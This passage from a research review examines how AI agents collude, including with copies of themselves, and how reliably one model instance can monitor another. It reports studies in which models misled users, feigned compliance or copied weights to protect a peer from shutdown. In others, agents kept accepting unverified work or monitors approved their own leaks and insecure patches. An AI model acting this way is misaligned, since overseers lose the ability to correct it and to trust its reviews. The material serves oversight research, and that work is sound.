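Agents can also collude without recognising each other. The manufacturer's agent could propose that both sides skip the checks, and the wholesaler's agent could agree, whatever model it runs on. Both agents might also skip the checks without any agreement or belief about each other, because each learned in training to treat routine paperwork as a formality.

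A reader commenting on the work of Panickssery and colleagues described how shared habits could affect reviews. A model reviews an answer, in effect, by answering the question itself and comparing the results. A copy is more likely to have reached the same answer, so the reviewer is more likely to approve that answer, even if it is wrong and the reviewer does not know who wrote it.

Behaving alike can also hurt the agents themselves. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used the Minority Game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. Some of the eleven agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, which disappeared when there were two or three. Six Pro agents did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents, as one would expect if the Pro agents tended to choose the same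 side, because six out of eleven is a majority. This was a small pilot with one pair of models and one prompt, but it shows why similar choices alone are poor evidence that agents are working together.

Researchers can distinguish the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the agents rely on recognition | If they rely on communication | If they share a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
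| Tell them that the copy is a different model | Collusion falls | Little change | Little change |
| Block their messages | Collusion continues if they already know they are copies | Collusion stops | Collusion continues |
| Secretly replace one copy with a different model | Collusion falls only if the other agent notices | Collusion continues if the new agent agrees | Collusion falls if the new agent has different habits |
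| Give each agent the same choice with no information about the other | Each follows the rules | Each follows the rules | Each breaks the rules in the same way |

A single test may not be enough to show whether recognising a copy leads to collusion. Blocking messages also removes evidence about who the counterpart is, and a model's name may affect behaviour because of that model's reputation. It is therefore better to vary the name and the ability to exchange messages, both separately and together.

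### Collusion that continued with a different model

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced partners in pairs of agents that were already colluding. In each episode, two agents checked separate pieces of Python code for bugs, and then each decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log. But the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rules always had to reject. Agents earned 10 points each time they accepted correct work or rejected incorrect work, and accepting usually earned more.

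Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and continued from it under different conditions. He did this with 15 pairs for each of three models, and both agents in a pair started on the same model. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What happened next | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
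|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continued | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stopped without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stopped and the agents knew | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| The reward continued, with a 10-point penalty and an audit message for accepting without the log | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| The reward stopped and a fresh copy replaced one agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reward stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

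Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going.

Running on the same model was not enough for collusion, since a fresh copy with the same weights never accepted unverified work. The agent that kept its memory went on accepting it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono also told this agent that its partner was new and had no memory of the earlier episodes. It still accepted 73% of the time, and none of the reasons it gave mentioned the change.

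If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Cahyono tested this with newcomers from all three models. The next table shows how often, in percent, the new pair accepted each other's work at least twice within five episodes.

| Agent that stayed | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 100 | 100 |
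| Gemini | 47 | 100 | 87 |

Collusion returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, so agents did not need to recognise a copy to collude. When the same pairs of models both started fresh, they colluded in 38 of 90 runs. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini both colluded more often with a DeepSeek newcomer than with one of their own kind, the opposite of what we would expect if recognition were the main cause. This is probably because DeepSeek so readily accepts unverified work.

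In 36 of the 45 saved histories, collusion began without an explicit agreement, when one agent relaxed the rule by itself. In the other nine, the agents first agreed in their messages to accept each other's work. But deleting the past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, though it had no effect on DeepSeek.

Cahyono attributes this to each agent learning from its own record that a summary was good enough, a belief that doesn't depend on who the partner is. This is close to a shared habit, but the agents acquired it during the task, not in training, so different models can pick it up if they face the same incentive.

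Cahyono's review of earlier work suggests that collusion depends on the type of agent. Simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because their strategies are fitted to the old one. But language models that set prices can collude with models of a different size.

The agents' behaviour may not count as collusion, because they could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. Cahyono considers accepting summaries a reasonable adaptation at first and sees its persistence as the problem. When he removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the complete logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they weren't determined to approve bad work. The experiment covered only one main type of task and only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so collusion may be less persistent in other tasks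 or pairs.

### Do models protect their copies?

An agent might also help another model because it cares what happens to that model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI agent from being shut down. Nobody asked the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did so against their users' instructions, by giving misleading information, interfering with the shutdown, pretending to comply or copying the other agent's weights. They did so even when the other agent had been uncooperative, but more often when it had cooperated well, with rates of up to 99%.

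*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models and again found more protection for cooperative peers, although some of the rates were quite different. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who might be fired. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI agent, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty to AI systems in particular. The replication did not compare copies with other models, so it is still unclear whether models protect their copies more.

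There is more direct evidence of favouritism in less extreme situations. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models comforted, helped or protected other agents across seven settings. In one setting, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. The model learned what the other agent was from a label.

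Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged across the settings, the difference between a model's own family and other families was at most 13 percentage points. When the other agent was also Claude, Claude acknowledged in 10% of cases that the agent's identity had influenced it, and denied this in 3%. In most cases it didn't mention identity.

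Cassel and colleagues don't know why the models have these preferences. A model may identify with its own family, reasonably trust agents that think as it does, or treat the label as a sign of group membership. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents from 18 OpenAI and Claude models into groups with arbitrary labels. The agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour each other. In the 15 OpenAI models, this preference almost disappeared if the group had treated everyone equally, and it reversed if the group had favoured outsiders. A model's name could work the same way, so that how copies treat each other would depend on what they had seen other copies do.

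Nobody has established that concern for other models leads to collusion, as Cassel and colleagues point out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether those agents cared about each other's welfare or regarded the whole group as themselves.

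## Can a model be trusted to monitor its own copy?

Developers often have one instance of a model review another instance's actions, so the reviewing copy can let a fault through even if the two never exchange a message. For example, the manufacturer could have a second instance of its model check every order before the purchasing agent places it.

One reason to use a copy is that a reviewer has to understand the work, and a company's most capable model is often the one already doing it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that larger models were generally better both at answering questions about a text and at judging answers to them. A copy is also readily available, since the company doesn't need a second supplier or have to share its documents with one.

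A copy is also cheaper than a person and doesn't get tired. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the riskier actions instead, so the reviewer is a copy of the agent when the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this uses a small number of extra tokens per action.

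The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

These figures describe a reviewer that is trying to do its job. In untrusted monitoring, developers can't assume that, because the monitor may be misaligned too. Using a copy increases this risk, because any bad goals that training gave the worker are also in the monitor's weights. Good test results are then weaker evidence of reliability, since a misaligned monitor could pass the tests and still approve harmful actions in deployment.

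A copy can be a poor monitor in three ways:

- It may have the same blind spots as the worker and miss the same faults.
- It may rate familiar text too highly, without any intention of helping the worker.
- It may recognise the copy and choose to be lenient, although the closest evidence, from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, is that Claude models sometimes knowingly mislabelled another Claude model's transcripts because of how the labels would be used, which doesn't require recognising a copy.

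### Mistakes that look right to a copy

A monitor that relies on its own knowledge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this leads judges to favour similar models. Models answered thousands of questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

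The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of two-option questions if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 91% instead, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

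Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

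The similarity measure used only the models' answer choices, which suggests that shared beliefs at least partly explain the judges' preference, though the judges may also have favoured similar models' writing style. They didn't need to recognise a model to favour it, and the effect extended well beyond their own families. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so switching to a better model may not remove the problem.

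### Do models favour their own writing?

The idea that models favour their own text because they recognise it comes from Panickssery and colleagues. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and asked in separate questions which was better and which it had written.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% after being trained on 500 articles to recognise theirs. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on one of two news collections showed the same effect when tested on the other.

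Labels had a less consistent effect. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the text wrongly labelled as theirs in only one of the two collections. Llama 2 showed no clear change in either.

At least some of the models' preference for their own summaries was unjustified, because pairs of models each preferred their own and couldn't both be right. But Panickssery and colleagues had no independent ratings of the summaries' quality, and they don't claim to have proved that self-recognition causes the preference. Familiarity could explain both the recognition and the preference, because a model's own text is more predictable to it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models gave predictable text higher scores. Quality could also explain both, since models tend to claim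 the better of two answers as their own.

The training may have created part of the link. Both questions asked the model to choose between two summaries by answering "1" or "2", so a habit of picking its own summary on one question could have carried over to the other.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later objected, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, that a model that got a difficult question wrong may also judge other answers to it badly. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 50% of the time, and prefers another model's wrong answer to the correct one 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points is self-preference.

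They applied this correction to four earlier experiments, including the one with news summaries, and it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the results, in percent and percentage points.

| Task | Judge | How often it favoured its own worse answer | Difference from how often it favoured another model's worse answer |
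|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, first collection | GPT-4 | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| News summaries, second collection | GPT-4 | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | +6.5 |
| Exam questions | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | +23.3 |

GPT-4 favoured a worse summary less often when it had written the summary itself than when another model had. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and it may have its own biases. The remaining bias tended to be larger in larger models, though the last two rows are based on only 50 and 58 questions.

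Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier experiments greatly overstated it. They tested the models as released, so their correction doesn't explain why training a model to recognise its own text made it prefer that text more.

### Monitors that go easy on their own actions

A monitor usually judges one action rather than choosing between two texts. Khullar and colleagues tested this with ten models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and their open-weight relatives. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

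- In the baseline, the monitor saw the action in a user message, in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the monitor's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

On coding tasks, the researchers ran tests to find out which patches worked. They scored the monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones.

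The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. A monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented it as the monitor's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

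Shared blind spots can't explain these results, because the monitor had the same weights and saw the same action in every format. The format alone can't explain them either, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own. The bias was strongest when a model rated its own work and that work appeared in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models recognise their own work in some way.

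Telling the monitor who had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the monitor, to another model, or to no one.

This is fairly good news for a company that uses a copy as a monitor. In the baseline, as in that arrangement, a second instance reads the first one's work in a new conversation, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect. Asking the working instance to check itself takes less computation, because the software can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation, but doing so brings back the bias. A test that uses other models' actions could also miss the bias, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show.

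The tasks were short and simple, so the baseline may not do as well on long projects. The experiment also doesn't show how a misaligned monitor would behave. These models were lenient even though they were very unlikely to be scheming, so leniency is poor evidence of a deliberate plot.

### Does disguising the author help?

If a model favours its own text because it recognises it as its own, changing the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested two ways of changing the text with five models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and explained its choices. It then judged its own answer against another model's in cases where only one was correct.

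The stronger models overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers beat those of other models 66% of the time according to the answer key, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answers 73% of the time. When a model's own answer was wrong, the model was more likely to prefer that answer if it also identified the answer as its own (correlation 0.63).

The first remedy was to have another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised and preferred their own wrong answers less often. The edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change.

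The second remedy was to have the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng expected this to reduce the bias further, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

Style still affected the stronger models' judgments. The three strongest judges became more likely to pick the other model's correct choice when the researchers attached the judge's own explanation to it. Restyling code without changing what it did also reduced self-recognition and made two Llama models better at judging the code.

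The original figures may overstate the bias that these remedies need to remove. Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading test with three models. After their correction, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured itself, by 6.5 percentage points.

Paraphrasing can't remove a belief that the worker and the monitor share. If both instances of the manufacturer's model misread a delivery clause in the same way, rewording the order won't help the monitor detect the mistake.

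Auto mode uses a more drastic form of redaction. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The redaction also removes most of the prose in which a copy might recognise its own style. The reviewer did worse at catching unauthorised actions when it could see the removed text. But without that text it can't check some facts, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

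### Does a monitor from another family make different mistakes?

Using a different model gets around self-recognition and might also reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the second possibility with 15 models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept a share of

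p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers read the models' verdicts from their text and also from their internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share that both accepted was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

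The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 27% of false claims, the share is 10.0%, slightly worse than the original 9.8%.

Individual pairs varied from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to test a particular pair than to rely on family names. Some different models are also closely related. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model with vision and the text-only Llama it was probably built on were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

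Gorbett and colleagues never paired a model with a copy of itself, and their models judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Two copies probably share more errors than two different models from the same family, so replacing a copy may help more than these figures suggest.

They also developed a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each monitor judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two monitors each accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' text answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both monitors had accepted. It misses the rest because at least one monitor accepts the false statement but rejects the true one.

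Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

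### A copy or a less accurate outsider?

Suppose the manufacturer has to choose between two monitors. One is a copy of its purchasing agent that misses 10% of faults in general, but half of the agent's own faults come from blind spots that the copy shares. The other is an outside model that misses 20% of faults.

Assume that the copy misses every shared fault and 10% of the others, while the outsider misses 20% of both kinds, independently of the copy. Assume also that all faults are equally serious, that the monitors raise equally many false alarms, and that neither is lenient on purpose. The copy then misses

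0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

of the agent's faults. For every 100 faults, the results are:

| Monitor | Shared faults missed (of 50) | Other faults missed (of 50) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| The outsider | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both, if either can stop an order | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The copy would be the better choice only if it shared less than about 11% of the agent's faults. A real outsider would probably share some too, but it would still miss fewer than the copy if it shared less than about 44%. Using both is safest, though it costs more and stops more good orders.

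The manufacturer could easily choose the wrong monitor if it tested both on faults from other sources. The copy would miss 10% of those faults and the outsider 20%, but the copy would miss almost three times as many of the agent's own faults as the outsider would.

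## How can researchers detect that a model has recognised a copy?

Suppose the manufacturer finds that its monitor approves too many bad orders. To choose a remedy, it needs to know whether the monitor recognises a copy's work or only shares the copy's blind spots. Researchers can't observe recognition directly, so they have to infer it from a model's choices, its internal activity or what it writes.

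### An experiment with four conditions

Two agents exchange a few messages about a joint order, and then each privately cooperates or defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent under test plays against either a copy of itself or a different model, and isn't told which. In half the games, the agents see each other's original messages, and in the other half they see only paraphrases written by a third model.

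The table gives invented cooperation rates for the agent under test, in percent, under three explanations of its behaviour.

| What affects the agent's choice | Copy, original messages | Different model, original messages | Copy, paraphrased messages | Different model, paraphrased messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy's style | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The content of the copy's messages | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
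| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the agent recognises a copy by its style, paraphrasing the messages should shrink the gap between its cooperation with the copy and its cooperation with the different model. A fall in cooperation with both would not be evidence that it recognises style, since paraphrased messages may sound stilted.

A gap that remains after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The copy may make proposals that suit the agent, or the agent may recognise the copy by what it says, such as an unusual choice of fruit. The paraphrasing may also have failed to disguise the copy. White and colleagues could still match rewritten conversations when they had enough of them, so researchers should check that a classifier can no longer identify the model behind the paraphrased messages.

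They could also have the agent's own model rewrite the different model's messages. If style matters, cooperation with the different model should then rise.

If the gap shrinks as predicted, that would show that the agent treats a copy's style differently, which is recognition in the functional sense. The agent need not have concluded that it was dealing with a copy, because it might just trust prose more when it finds that prose easy to predict.

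### What the experiment has to control

Researchers should compare how often the agent under test cooperates with a copy and with a different model, not how often both players cooperate. Suppose the agent cooperates in 70% of games whoever it plays, and the different model does so in 40%. Two copies of the agent will both cooperate in 0.7² = 49% of games, while the agent and the different model will both cooperate in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. This 21-point difference would look like recognition even though neither model had recognised its opponent.

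The two counterparts' messages should also match in quality and length. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B mostly lost its ability to tell its own text from other AI models' text once all the texts had the same length. Researchers can also control for quality by testing both models as the agent. If each cooperates more with its own copies, the difference can't be due to one model writing better messages.

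Researchers have to hide the models' names in both the prompts and the messages. In the first two studies by Long and Teplica, telling a model that it was playing against itself changed contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts.

The experiment also needs a correlated stranger, a different model that usually makes the same choices as the agent. Researchers can find one by giving several models the same decisions in separate sessions. Models in an earlier experiment cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. An agent that does the same here may be responding to the similarity of their decisions rather than to a shared identity.

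Finally, researchers can use the game to detect recognition only if the agent treats a known copy differently. They can check this with extra games in which they truthfully tell the agent that it faces a copy. GPT-5.4 mini would probably fail this check, because it defected at every similarity score in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues. Its choices in this game then wouldn't show whether it had recognised a copy. If an agent changes its behaviour only when it is told about the copy, it probably hasn't recognised the copy by itself.

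### How many games are enough?

To tell a cooperation rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of games needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 games per condition. With 50 games per condition, researchers would detect the difference about one time in six.

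But 385 games are enough only to compare the copy with the different model. Testing the prediction about paraphrasing means comparing two gaps, each with its own sampling error. If paraphrasing removes the 10-point gap, detecting the change takes about 780 games per condition, or 3,100 across all four. If it halves the gap, detecting the change takes about 3,100 games per condition.

Running more games with one prompt doesn't show that the result holds for other prompts. The effects Long and Teplica found mostly shrank when they reworded their prompts, so the games should use many wordings, with the same set used in each of the four conditions.

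### A direction that controls claims of authorship

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs of recognition instead of relying on the model's choices. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change across these numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, strengthen it or remove it.

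Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction related to authorship in Llama 3 8B. They first showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. In three of four collections of texts, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 57% to 66% of comparisons. It did no better than chance in the fourth, and the base version was at chance in all four.

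To find the direction, the researchers took 734 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, that Llama had judged correctly and with confidence. They asked about each text again, this time with answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs for which Llama got both texts right. They then subtracted Llama's average activations for the human texts from its average activations for its own texts. Finally, they removed any part of the result that merely made Llama more likely to output words such as "Yes", "A" or "I".

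Adding this direction at layers 14 to 16, at the right strength, made Llama claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made Llama deny having written any of them. Removing the direction cut its claims from about 50% of texts to under 30% but didn't affect its answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers added the direction only to the text that Llama was reading, Llama became more likely to claim that text, and it switched its choice when it had to pick between two.

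There is less evidence that Llama normally relies on the direction to recognise its writing. The reported correlations between the direction's strength in a text and Llama's probability of claiming or denying authorship were no larger than 0.14, so the direction explained at most about 2% of the variation. Removing the direction from single texts lowered Llama's confidence in the correct answer in 56% to 58% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

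The direction may also represent something broader than authorship. It was strongest in cheerful, conversational texts and weakest in unpleasant or technical ones, which suggests that it tracks how much a text sounds like an AI assistant. If it were stronger in a copy's offer than in a human clerk's, that would be weak evidence that the model had recognised a copy. Comparing the copy's offer with one from another company's assistant would be a better test. Finding no difference there wouldn't rule out recognition, because a direction built from a few hundred short texts can't capture every sign of authorship.

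The base version of Llama contained information that its answers didn't reflect. The direction was stronger when the model read its own texts than when it read human ones, but this was unrelated to its answers about who wrote each text.

### A mark that follows the label

Li and colleagues, who asked 25 models about the same text in the assistant, user and system roles, also measured the distance D between the resulting activations. A model marks its own role if the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version stands apart, which makes this ratio small:

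R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system).

A layer counted as carrying the mark if this ratio was smaller than the equivalent ratios for the other two roles in at least 80% of 75 texts. The table compares this mark with the models' answers about who wrote the text.

| | Models that recognised text in the assistant's turn as theirs | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
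| Models with the mark | 7 | 6 |
| Models without the mark | 0 | 12 |

If the mark had nothing to do with recognition, all seven would fall in the top row only 0.4% of the time.

Removing the mark stopped models from claiming text in their own turn, and adding it made them claim text from the user's turn, although this second effect varied widely in size. Random edits of the same size had much smaller effects. The models still got at least 93% of answers right when asked to multiply two numbers or repeat a number from the text, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

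The mark also affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message says they have chosen a secret number. If that message is in the model's own turn, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it is in the user's turn, the model should guess. In each version of the game that worked without edits, at least one of the two edits changed the model's role in the expected direction, and neither had the opposite effect.

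However, the mark depends on the source label, not on who wrote the text. The researchers used prepared descriptions instead of the models' own output, and seven models accepted them as their own because of the turn they appeared in. A copy wrote the wholesaler's offer, but the offer wouldn't carry the mark because it arrives outside the assistant's turn. A sales clerk's words would carry the mark if the software placed them in the assistant's turn.

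A positive result on this test therefore shows that a model tracks which turns the software assigns to it. Neither a positive nor a negative result shows whether the model can recognise a copy. To test for that, researchers would have to keep the label fixed and change the author. They could put messages from a copy and from a different model in the user's turn, and see whether the copy's messages produce activations closer to those for the model's own role. G. and Lindsey varied the author in this way when they put answers by different models in the user's turn, but they measured the entropy of Llama's predictions instead of these activations.

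### Can a model's own account be trusted?

A model's written reasoning is easier to examine than its activations. If an agent writes "this sounds like me", it has at least considered that it may be facing a copy, but the remark may be a guess and may have no effect on its choice. Researchers need to compare how often such remarks appear with copies and with other models. If an agent suspects a copy in 30 of 100 games against copies and in 28 of 100 games against other models, its suspicions are almost no evidence that it is facing one.

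A lack of such remarks isn't good evidence against recognition. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, ran 480 rounds of a task like Cahyono's, in which two agents review work they can't fully check. They classed 229 rounds as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' explanations and reflections and found reasoning about collusion in only two of them. The researchers don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, the agents had no plan to mention.

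Asking the agent directly has different problems. An agent asked "Is the other agent you?" may answer about identity, so "Does the other agent run on the same model as you?" is a better question. Asking before the agent has made its choice may prompt it to look for signs of a copy, so the question should come afterwards. Even then, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent recognised the copy during the game. In the haggis experiment, for example, Llama checked its reply only when it had to give a verdict.

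The answers also depend on the character a model is playing. In the experiment by G., Llama denied writing the summaries it had written as a pirate, but said it had written summaries that came from its base version. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the text sounds familiar, while a "no" may reflect caution, an unusual prompt or a real failure to recognise the copy.

Combining the methods helps with these ambiguous cases. In the next table, "yes" means that the measure differs between copies and other models in an experiment with the controls above.

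| Internal activity | Choices | The model's answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model recognises copies and can report it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model recognises copies and acts on this without reporting it |
| Yes | No | No | The model registers a difference but doesn't use it in this game |
| No | Yes | No | The internal measure misses what the model is using |
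| No | No | Yes | The question itself led the model to compare the texts |

The second row doesn't prove concealment, because the model may be unable to put the difference into words. This seems to be the case for Llama, whose predictions respond to its own text although its answers about authorship don't. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that the model can report the same recognition in other circumstances, such as when it has nothing to gain from staying silent.

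### Detecting collusion from several agents' activations

Collusion involves at least two agents, so comparing their activations may reveal more than examining one agent alone. Rose and colleagues simulated committees of four agents voting on matters such as medical or financial decisions. In some runs, they prompted two of the agents to steer the vote secretly and let those two exchange private messages first. They trained a probe on the agents' activations to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones.

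The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers tried several ways to combine the scores. If s₁ is the highest score and s₄ the lowest, one method calculates

(s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2,

which is large when two agents stand apart from the others. Another method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

They then tested the probes on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. Each pair invented its own code. For each of four models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, meaning it nearly always rated a colluding game above an honest one. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour in the conversation, flagged every game, including the honest ones.

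Results were worse on other tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews or manipulating share prices. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion. In the 480 rounds where nobody had told the agents to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

One likely reason is that the probes had learned to detect the instruction to collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. They also let some agents choose freely whether to collude, and trained a separate probe on those choices.

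| Probe | Comparison | AUROC (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Rose and colleagues | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as negative examples | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe | The same agents, with the instruction removed from the text it reads | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices | The same agents, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

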